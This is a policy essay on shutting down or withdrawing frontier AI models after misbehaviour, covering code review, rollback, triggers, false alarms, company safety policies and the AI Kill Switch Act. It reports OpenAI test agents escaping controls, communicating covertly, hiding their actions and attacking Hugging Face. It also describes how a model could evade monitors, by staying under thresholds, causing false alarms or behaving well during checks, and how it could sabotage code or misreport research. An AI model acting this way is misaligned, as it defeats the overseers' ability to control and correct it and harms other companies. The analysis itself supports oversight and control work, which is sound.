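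The amount of work to check has grown extremely fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its products in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. In September the share was over 90%, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's securities filing. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

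Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a review would take. If Claude writes 90% of the code, and the total per engineer is 45 times the 2024 volume, then Claude produces about 40 days' worth of 2024 code per engineer each day. If an engineer can carefully check code ten times as fast as engineers wrote it in 2024, reviewing one day of Claude's output would take the whole engineering staff about four days, and reviewing three months of it would take about a year. Code volume is a crude measure of work, and only the code written by the withdrawn version would need checking, but even a quarter of those three months' output would occupy the whole staff for about three months.

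Ordinary code review is already under strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that coding agents increased the output of code, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Those reviewers were looking for honest mistakes. Searching for sabotage would take more time per line, because a capable saboteur would make its changes look ordinary.

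Other AI models would have to do much of the checking. The withdrawn model cannot check itself, and an earlier version might overlook the same things or share the same aims. A model from another developer would be more independent, though the company would have to show its private code to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own machines. People could then concentrate on the places where a hidden change would do the most harm, such as the code that controls access, monitors agents or trains new models.

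Relying on AI for so long may also have weakened the standards that reviewers use. Carlucci and colleagues described "codebase saturation", in which an agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation that people use to recognize what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may come to share it. Reviewers also usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. After a defection, it would be better to withhold the explanations from reviewers.

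Some of the work is not code. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If Claude recommended dropping a line of research or reported that an experiment had failed, the company may have acted on that months ago, and there may be no file to restore.

### Rollback as a condition of operation

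A company can lose the ability to roll back without anyone deciding to give it up. Engineers may remove the software that ran the old version, or customers may come to need features that version lacks. The company may also start using the newest model to monitor other agents, or to operate the tools needed to replace it.

Carlucci and colleagues treated this as one of eight hazards. Their method starts from a dangerous state, in this case a deployment whose dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown, and turns it into requirements for avoiding the state, getting out of it and recovering from the damage:

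| Constraint | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| SC-8a | Avoid any technical or operational dependency that would prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown, at every point during operation |
| SC-8b | If such a dependency arises, detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the AI system takes any further safety-relevant actions |
| SC-8c | If losses result, stop or isolate the AI system by other means, such as shutting down its machines, cutting its network or canceling its credentials, then repair the damage and remove the dependency before using the system again |

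SC-8b goes furthest, because it makes a working rollback a condition for continuing to run the model. If a company tested its fallback every month and one month the old version failed to start, the newer model's agents would have to stop changing security code or training systems until engineers had fixed the fallback. Managers would then have a strong reason to keep it working, since neglecting it would hold up their own projects, whereas without such a rule a broken fallback causes them no trouble until somebody needs it.

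These constraints are not in force anywhere. Carlucci and colleagues derived them for an imaginary typical developer from public documents, and did not claim to know whether real companies violate them. They also did not rank the hazards, because the data needed to judge each one's likelihood or severity are not public. SC-8a is probably too strict if read literally, since any model that people find useful will create some dependence. How strict it is in practice therefore depends largely on what "safe" means. For a chatbot, a safe rollback may just mean that the old version starts and answers properly. For a model that helps run a hospital, it would also mean that the staff can do their work with the old version or without one, and only an exercise at the hospital can establish whether they can.

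### Keeping the withdrawn weights

After a serious incident, a company may want to delete the model. O'Brien and colleagues list deletion among their forms of shutdown, which go as far as physically destroying equipment. Deletion is very hard to reverse, because training is expensive and a new run would probably not produce exactly the same model.

The withdrawn weights are valuable evidence. Researchers can use them to try to reproduce the misbehavior and develop a test for it, then run that test on the fallback and on any model trained on the withdrawn model's output. They can also compare the withdrawn model with saved checkpoints to find when the flaw appeared, and so how far back the company has to go. They could give the model copies of its old assignments and see where it tries to cause harm, which would help reviewers decide what to inspect first. OpenAI solved the goblin problem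 similarly, by comparing outputs from the model's training and finding that one reward gave higher scores to those that mentioned creatures. The investigation also gave the company new tools for examining its models. A model that hides its faults from testers would be harder to study than one with a verbal habit.

If the company keeps the weights, someone could steal them. Carlucci and colleagues noted that two Anthropic risk reports from early 2026 described security meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or national governments. Researchers also have to run the model to study it, which gives it another chance to escape. As long as the weights exist, the company can also put the model back on sale, and its managers may be tempted to do so before anyone understands what went wrong.

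A company can reduce these risks by encrypting the weights, storing them on machines without a network connection, and requiring several people to approve each use. Researchers can run the model on isolated computers that have no access to the company's code or other agents. An outside body could hold one of the keys, so managers could not bring the model back on their own.

Keeping a withdrawn model adds little danger from theft if the company also stores several equally capable models. The case for deleting it is stronger if it is far more capable than anything else available, particularly once researchers have learned what they can from it. But the company should first be sure that no copy has escaped, because defenders would need the original to test ways of recognizing and stopping the escaped copy.

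## Triggers set in advance

A developer that has kept an earlier version in working order still has to decide when to switch to it. The developer can make that decision during the incident or settle much of it beforehand with a trigger.

One reason to set triggers in advance is that incidents can escalate quickly, as the July attack on Hugging Face did in less than 13 hours. A company could easily spend that long working out how serious an alarm is, which team should deal with it, and who may stop an expensive project. Months before anything goes wrong, it can choose the team, decide who has the authority to stop a project, and partly settle how to judge an alarm's seriousness.

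A trigger also helps people resist pressure in the moment. Stopping a model immediately disrupts colleagues who lose their work or customers whose software breaks, whereas the harm from carrying on is uncertain. An on-call engineer would need a lot of confidence to halt a major training run because of a suspicion. With a trigger, the engineer only has to show that its condition was met. Senior managers face much heavier commercial pressure, but to keep the model running they would have to overrule a policy they had approved.

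Committing in advance has drawbacks. Nobody can foresee every case, so a trigger will sometimes require an obviously pointless shutdown. A company might also avoid running a test because the result could oblige it to stop, and an AI system that knew the threshold might stay just below it. It therefore seems best to treat a trigger as a minimum, so that people must act when its condition is met but can also act before then.

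### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. The example here is for a company that worries its coding agents might alter the logs of their own work:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What staff or software will look at | An hourly comparison of each log with a second copy that the agents cannot edit |
| Threshold | How much is enough to act | Any missing entry that no employee authorized |
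| Action | What has to happen | Suspend every agent running the same version on that project |
| Person responsible | Who has to do it | The security engineer on duty, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | How soon | 15 minutes after the alert, after which software suspends the agents |
| Condition for restarting | When work may resume | A manager from another department confirms in writing that staff have explained the missing entry |

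If the threshold is vague, such as "serious misbehavior", the engineer on duty still has to make the same difficult judgment. If no named person is responsible, each team may assume that another is handling the alarm. Without a deadline, an investigation can continue for days while the model keeps working. The condition for restarting is probably the easiest part to forget, because everyone is thinking about how to stop. If it is missing, work resumes when people get impatient, whether or not anyone knows what went wrong.

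### False alarms

Early defections are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. For example, if a model has a 0.1% chance of defecting in any given week, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with a defection and 1% of weeks without one, only about 8% of alarms will be real. These numbers are invented, but most alarms will be false whenever defections are rarer than false alarms.

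In 100,000 such weeks, the model would defect in 100, and the monitor would catch 90 of those. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, would be real. Staff who always accepted the most likely explanation would dismiss every alarm. They would be right about 11 times out of 12 but would miss all 90 defections the monitor had caught.

A more sensitive monitor does not necessarily help. If it caught 99% of defections but raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary weeks, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

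If there is an 8% chance that a defection is real, a response that would prevent all the harm from it is justified when that harm would be more than about 12 times the cost of the response. A one-hour pause that costs $100,000 is therefore justified if a real defection would do more than about $1.2 million of harm. A full withdrawal that costs $1 billion is justified only if the defection would do more than about $12 billion of harm.

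The pause also gives investigators time to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose they confirm 90% of real alarms and mistakenly confirm 1% of false ones. They would confirm 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would be real about 89% of the time. Full withdrawal would then be worthwhile even if it prevented only slightly more harm than it caused. This supports pausing quickly and reversibly on weak evidence, then withdrawing the model everywhere once someone has confirmed the alarm.

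The investigators would clear 998 alarms, nine of which would be real. A cleared model would still have about a 0.9% chance of having defected, nine times the chance before the alarm, so a developer should watch it more closely for a while after restarting it.

This sequence depends on the second check being independent of the first. If the investigators use another copy of the same monitor, or accept the model's own explanation, they may repeat the original mistake. A defecting model might also behave well until the check is over. If the possible harm is large enough, the developer should not wait for confirmation. With $100 billion at stake, a withdrawal that costs $1 billion is worthwhile even if the chance that the model has defected is only 8%.

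Real companies have far more alarms than in this example. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of them, after AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest. Most flags presumably concern minor problems, but nobody can be sure without checking them.

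Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, or about 5 million hours of agent work a week. If every flag paused one agent for half an hour, the company would lose 50,000 agent hours a week, or about 1%. If a person also spent half an hour on every flag, the company would need 1,250 full-time employees to do the checking. It therefore looks practical to pause single agents briefly and automatically, but not to have a person review every pause. Other AI systems would have to decide which agents could resume, and people would see only the most serious cases.

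The 90% detection rate in the example is also generous, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of its 40 simulated attacks every time.

### OpenAI's response in July 2026

OpenAI had alarms before the attack on Hugging Face, and it had a plan for responding to safety incidents. But the people who saw the first signs did not treat them as a reason to stop.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. After an alert on June 27, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

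On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, according to its technical report. By July 8, the agents had a new message board.

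Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the evaluation runs involved. On July 20 it linked the runs to the attack and told Hugging Face.

After that, OpenAI responded much more broadly. It shut down the research models, quarantined their weights, and paused all use of its most advanced models in research clusters for work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each project separately.

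OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August.

The June responders knew about the message board, but no rule required them to stop the test because of it. If OpenAI had required a pause whenever agents communicated without permission, the test would have stopped two weeks before the attack. On July 7 there was no condition for restarting. The responders had fixed a security hole, which is often enough after an ordinary break-in, but nobody had to explain why the agents had exploited it or show that they would not look for another.

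These gaps are easier to see afterwards. How reasonable the June advice was depends partly on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. But OpenAI concluded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, responders had instead needed a reason to stop.

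OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute period begins.

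Most alarms are likely to be false, so responders who pause only when they think a defection is more likely than not will rarely pause. Under the new rule, they pause unless someone can rule out a defection, even if the alarm has only an 8% chance of being real.

If OpenAI meets both targets, the pause could come up to an hour after the system finds a problem. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack, but it could be too slow for an agent that can copy itself elsewhere in a few minutes.

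OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It requires monitoring of models in its more powerful Astra class whenever they use tools.

OpenAI was also working on a list of behaviors that staff must report to more senior people. The list includes trying to get around a security boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, and bypassing another company's defenses. Planned tools would let responders stop every evaluation of a certain kind at once, and would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to the alert. The eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

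Automatic shutdown would be faster, and managers could not persuade anyone to delay it. But every false alarm would also cause a shutdown. Stopping an internal evaluation would mostly waste researchers' time, but stopping a model that a hospital relies on could endanger patients. Anyone who learned what set off the shutdown could also trigger it deliberately to disable the service. An AI system might cause false alarms until its operators raised the threshold or turned the mechanism off.

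Software could sensibly suspend internal agents immediately, and perhaps block a public model from using its riskiest tools, while people decide whether to withdraw the model altogether. Someone would also have to test the mechanism regularly. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, a month after the company announced the new rule.

The condition for restarting was the least developed part, and in August OpenAI was still working out who could approve a restart. Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed that all models at least as capable as the one that defected should stop until an independent group agrees to restart them. In July this would probably have taken GPT-5.6 Sol off the market, because Sol was similar in scale to the research model that led the attack and had also taken part. OpenAI stopped the research models but kept selling Sol.

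Deciding who approves the restart may become harder. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model, but expected that companies might soon start handing these decisions to AI agents. An agent built on the same weights as the model that defected would be a poor judge of whether to restart that model.

### Warning levels

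Governments and companies also need a way to compare incidents. IST's scale resembles the British government's terrorism threat levels. It runs from 0, where there are no signs of AI systems escaping control, to 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised and large-scale harm is occurring. Signs of escape include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

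At level 1, these signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 3 covers similar incidents that recur across different products or uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, at least three signs in one case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm.

OpenAI's July incident is hard to place on the scale. It began in an internal evaluation, which suggests level 1. But the agents undermined security controls, looked for ways to hide what they had done and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. If two careful officials can disagree by three levels, the scale will be little help in the first hours of an emergency.

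The levels are also incomplete as triggers because they describe evidence and thresholds but do not specify an action, a responsible person or a deadline. A developer could add these, since IST wanted organizations to agree on their responses before an incident reached a critical level. For example, the developer might suspend the affected deployment at level 2 and withdraw the model everywhere at level 3. Waiting for level 4 would be risky, as IST warns that by then such systems may be widely used and may act too fast for people to contain them.

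The scale seems more useful for following a gradual change across the industry. Someone still has to decide which level applies. IST's February 2026 report presented evidence of all seven of its signs, some of it from products already in use, but did not assign a current level.

### Halting conditions in company policies

Many developers have published safety policies with conditions for stopping work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares 12 safety policies. In December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

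The conditions that companies set in advance for stopping mainly concern what a model can do. A company commits to stop if a dangerous ability appears before adequate safeguards are ready. A model could defect without reaching any of the ability thresholds, so a policy meant for early defections also needs conditions based on what a model has done.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds. The company does not release a model with "High" abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" abilities also needs adequate safeguards during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then decides whether to deploy the model.

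In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of Astra after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The slowdown is fairly good evidence that a threshold set in advance can change what a company does, although the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI another strong reason to be careful.

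In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level of ability before its safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence.

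Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it must match their precautions before continuing.

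Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but has no duty to. The gap is serious because companies have the strongest incentive to hurry when a race is close.

Not every change in 2026 weakened the policies:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect on the duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause and added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Weaker duty, more disclosure |
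| April 2 | Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it sees fit | Permission without a duty |
| May 28 | OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets Californian and European requirements | Its older framework remained the basis |
| July 8 | Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so that a steady overall pace of progress does not count | Narrower threshold |
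| August 18 | OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule and plans to revise its Preparedness Framework | New duty for internal work, with the older thresholds under review |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a delay to its newest model | A pause without a stated duty |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold it revised in July, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of the company's research, but they show how hard it can be to say which model a trigger applies to.

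Crossing this threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plan lists measures such as logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and having outside experts review its risk reports. Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic nevertheless announced a six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applied to the general release of new advanced models.

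The delay is evidence that a company may hold back a model even when its policy doesn't clearly require it to. But the delay is weak as a trigger, because Anthropic chose when to begin it and the condition for release is that Anthropic is satisfied.

### Whether a company can bind itself

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders to untie him. This worked because the sailors controlled the ropes. A safety policy is a much weaker constraint on a company that can rewrite it.

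Anthropic's version history gives several examples of rules being relaxed. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished a set of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would prevent rushed, poorer evaluations. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its next security standard had to protect against, eight days before it announced that the standard was in force. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company can nearly always find a sensible reason to relax a rule that has become inconvenient.

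OpenAI may face a similar temptation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards, and the new monitoring supports that claim. The timing is still awkward because a threshold is most useful when a model is about to cross it.

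Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any safety promise from an AI company worthless.

A published policy can be useful even if the company may later abandon it. Anthropic evaluated its own compliance and published its failures, which it would have had little reason to do without a policy. Publishing a promise also lets employees and journalists see when a company breaks it. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Disclosure can make breaking a promise more embarrassing, but it is not a substitute for making one.

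Anthropic's argument about competitors is also weaker for early defections. A company might reasonably fear that pausing a well-behaved model would let a less careful rival take the lead. But if its own model is stealing credentials or sabotaging research, the company has a selfish reason to stop it, whatever its rivals are doing. A developer could therefore promise unconditionally to pause a model that acts against it, even if it won't promise to pause every model that reaches a certain level of ability.

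A promise can also be useful in an emergency even if the company could change it later. A defection may require a decision within the hour, and changing Anthropic's policy takes several steps. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose the change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties. But the company only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, so a determined board could change the policy quickly. The promise would be much stronger if any change that loosens a trigger had a waiting period of, say, 90 days, or if triggers could not be changed during an open incident.

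A contract binds more firmly, because one party usually can't change it alone. Researchers at Redwood Research have recommended that contracts for AI models let the developer withdraw a model suddenly. A good clause would let the developer act without notice or a full explanation and include the exception to availability guarantees that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. It would also set a deadline for cloud companies and other resellers to remove the model and confirm that they have. Customers could ask for a refund or a tested fallback in return.

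Such a clause allows the developer to withdraw a model but doesn't require it to. Anthropic already has an officer who reviews major contracts for consistency with its safety policy, and who would be the obvious person to check that they include this right.

To create a duty, the developer would have to promise someone else that it would stop when certain evidence appeared. Most customers would be poor enforcers because they want the model to keep running and might willingly waive the promise. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage has a better reason to insist on it. An independent safety body could also insist on it, particularly if the developer could not restart the model without the body's approval.

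In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". METR notes that California now requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. But the developers still write those frameworks, and they have a reason to promise less if they expect their promises to be enforced.

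## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

A government can stop a model even if its developer never promised to stop it, if a law gives officials that power. Congress has not passed a law for this purpose. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

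### Export law as a shutdown power

The Commerce Department usually has to publish a new export rule and take comments on it. It can skip this step by sending a company an "is informed" letter requiring a license for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The June letter was of this kind. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to people from every foreign country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

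The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This rule fits model weights well, but customers never receive the weights. They use the model remotely, like other cloud services, which the department has treated as outside its export rules. In 2016 it also explained that having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

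The department could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country excludes finished software, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct some of the original code from it.

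Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised another possibility. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. But the letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answers. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later essay, which could draw on the letter's text, called the letter's legal backing novel and uncertain. The House of Representatives apparently had doubts too, since in January it passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology from abroad. A legal-technology company challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gives a court less reason to settle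 the question.

Even if the order was lawful, export law is a poor tool against a defecting model because it can only restrict foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June. A developer that could might obey the same order and keep selling the model to Americans, and its American staff could keep running agents built on it. That may be acceptable if the danger is a foreign spy, but a misaligned model is no safer with American users. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider identifying which of their users were foreign nationals. If they do, the next such order will stop less use of a model than the first one did.

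Anthropic objected more to the process than to the government having the power. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. It supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

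Anthropic had proposed such a power two days before the letter arrived. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal covered models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm and tied fines to a company's worldwide revenue. Quartz (2026) lists loss of control among the four kinds of risk the proposal covered.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a different account of the June order. He said officials turned to export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the weakness or pull the model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order. The order could have been a fair response to an uncooperative company or the latest round of a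 feud. The letter set no standard that outsiders could check the facts against.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, saw the case as a reason to pass a proper statute. He wrote in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that the government had to improvise with a trade law that had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

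### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23. It would give shutdown powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

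Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have applied to it before 2027. Officials might be able to cover new models by treating all of a company's models as one system. The department would also have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so it could close the gap itself.

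Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The first of these is not limited to customers, so it should include a company's own use of the model. But the bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require companies to rehearse one. Within 180 days, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. A company also commits no violation if it corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, so after a failure like that of OpenAI's kill switch in September, it could avoid a fine by repairing the switch in that time. The grace period may encourage companies to look for faults, but requiring regular tests would give them a stronger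 reason to look.

Before the department writes its rules, it must consider a graduated set of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it and shutting it down. They also include moving any work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This last measure is the closest the bill comes to requiring a fallback, but the department could consider it and leave it out of the rules. Lieu described the bill as graduated by design, with shutdown as the last resort, but the text requires only that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

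Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the company's premises, and report to Congress.

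The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not say how long an order lasts or what the company must show to get it lifted.

Fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be crushing for a company near the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. But a developer whose model brings in more than about $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could take in more by paying the fine than by obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the law, and a company that ignored the court's order would face much more serious consequences.

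At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, when it will otherwise lapse and need to be reintroduced. Its chances this year look poor. In September, sources told Gold that the only viable AI safety bill before 2027 was a different one, then being prepared in the Senate (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Next year may be more favorable, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown ability, though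 poll questions rarely mention the downsides of a shutdown.

### Two incidents the bill would probably have missed

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they said it addressed the problems behind two recent events, the June order against Anthropic's models and the July attack on Hugging Face. The bill has four kinds of covered incident, and neither event fits them well:

| Covered incident | June: a way around Fable 5's safeguards | July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
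|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | No | None known |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | No | No known damage on that scale |
| The model hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring | No | Probably, but during a test |
| Loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Hard to argue | Yes, but during a test |

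The concern in June was misuse, and nobody had reported any harm. The new law allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, so the secretary could not have used it to withdraw the model, even if officials were right about the danger.

For defections, this requirement is less of a problem than it appears, because a model that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if it has hurt nobody. If a company's coding agent secretly copied passwords, the department could act before the agent used them. The definition of loss of control does not require harm either. It is so broad that it might include an agent that deletes a customer's database while trying to fix an error, which Lieu says happened to a software company in April.

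The exclusion for testing is a larger problem. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing. (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) Government lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could cover a test that went badly wrong. OpenAI would have had a good chance of winning this argument.

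A second obstacle is that OpenAI had never sold the research prototype. The bill places duties on companies that offer a covered system to others and earn money from it, and it is unclear whether a company covered because of one model also has duties for its unreleased models. The bill would therefore have been easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the prototype, although the prototype did more of the damage.

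CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, objects that the exclusion covers the events that prompted the bill. The timing suggests a more innocent explanation. The draft published by Lieu's office is timestamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters could not have had that attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion. They left it in when they introduced the bill ten days later.

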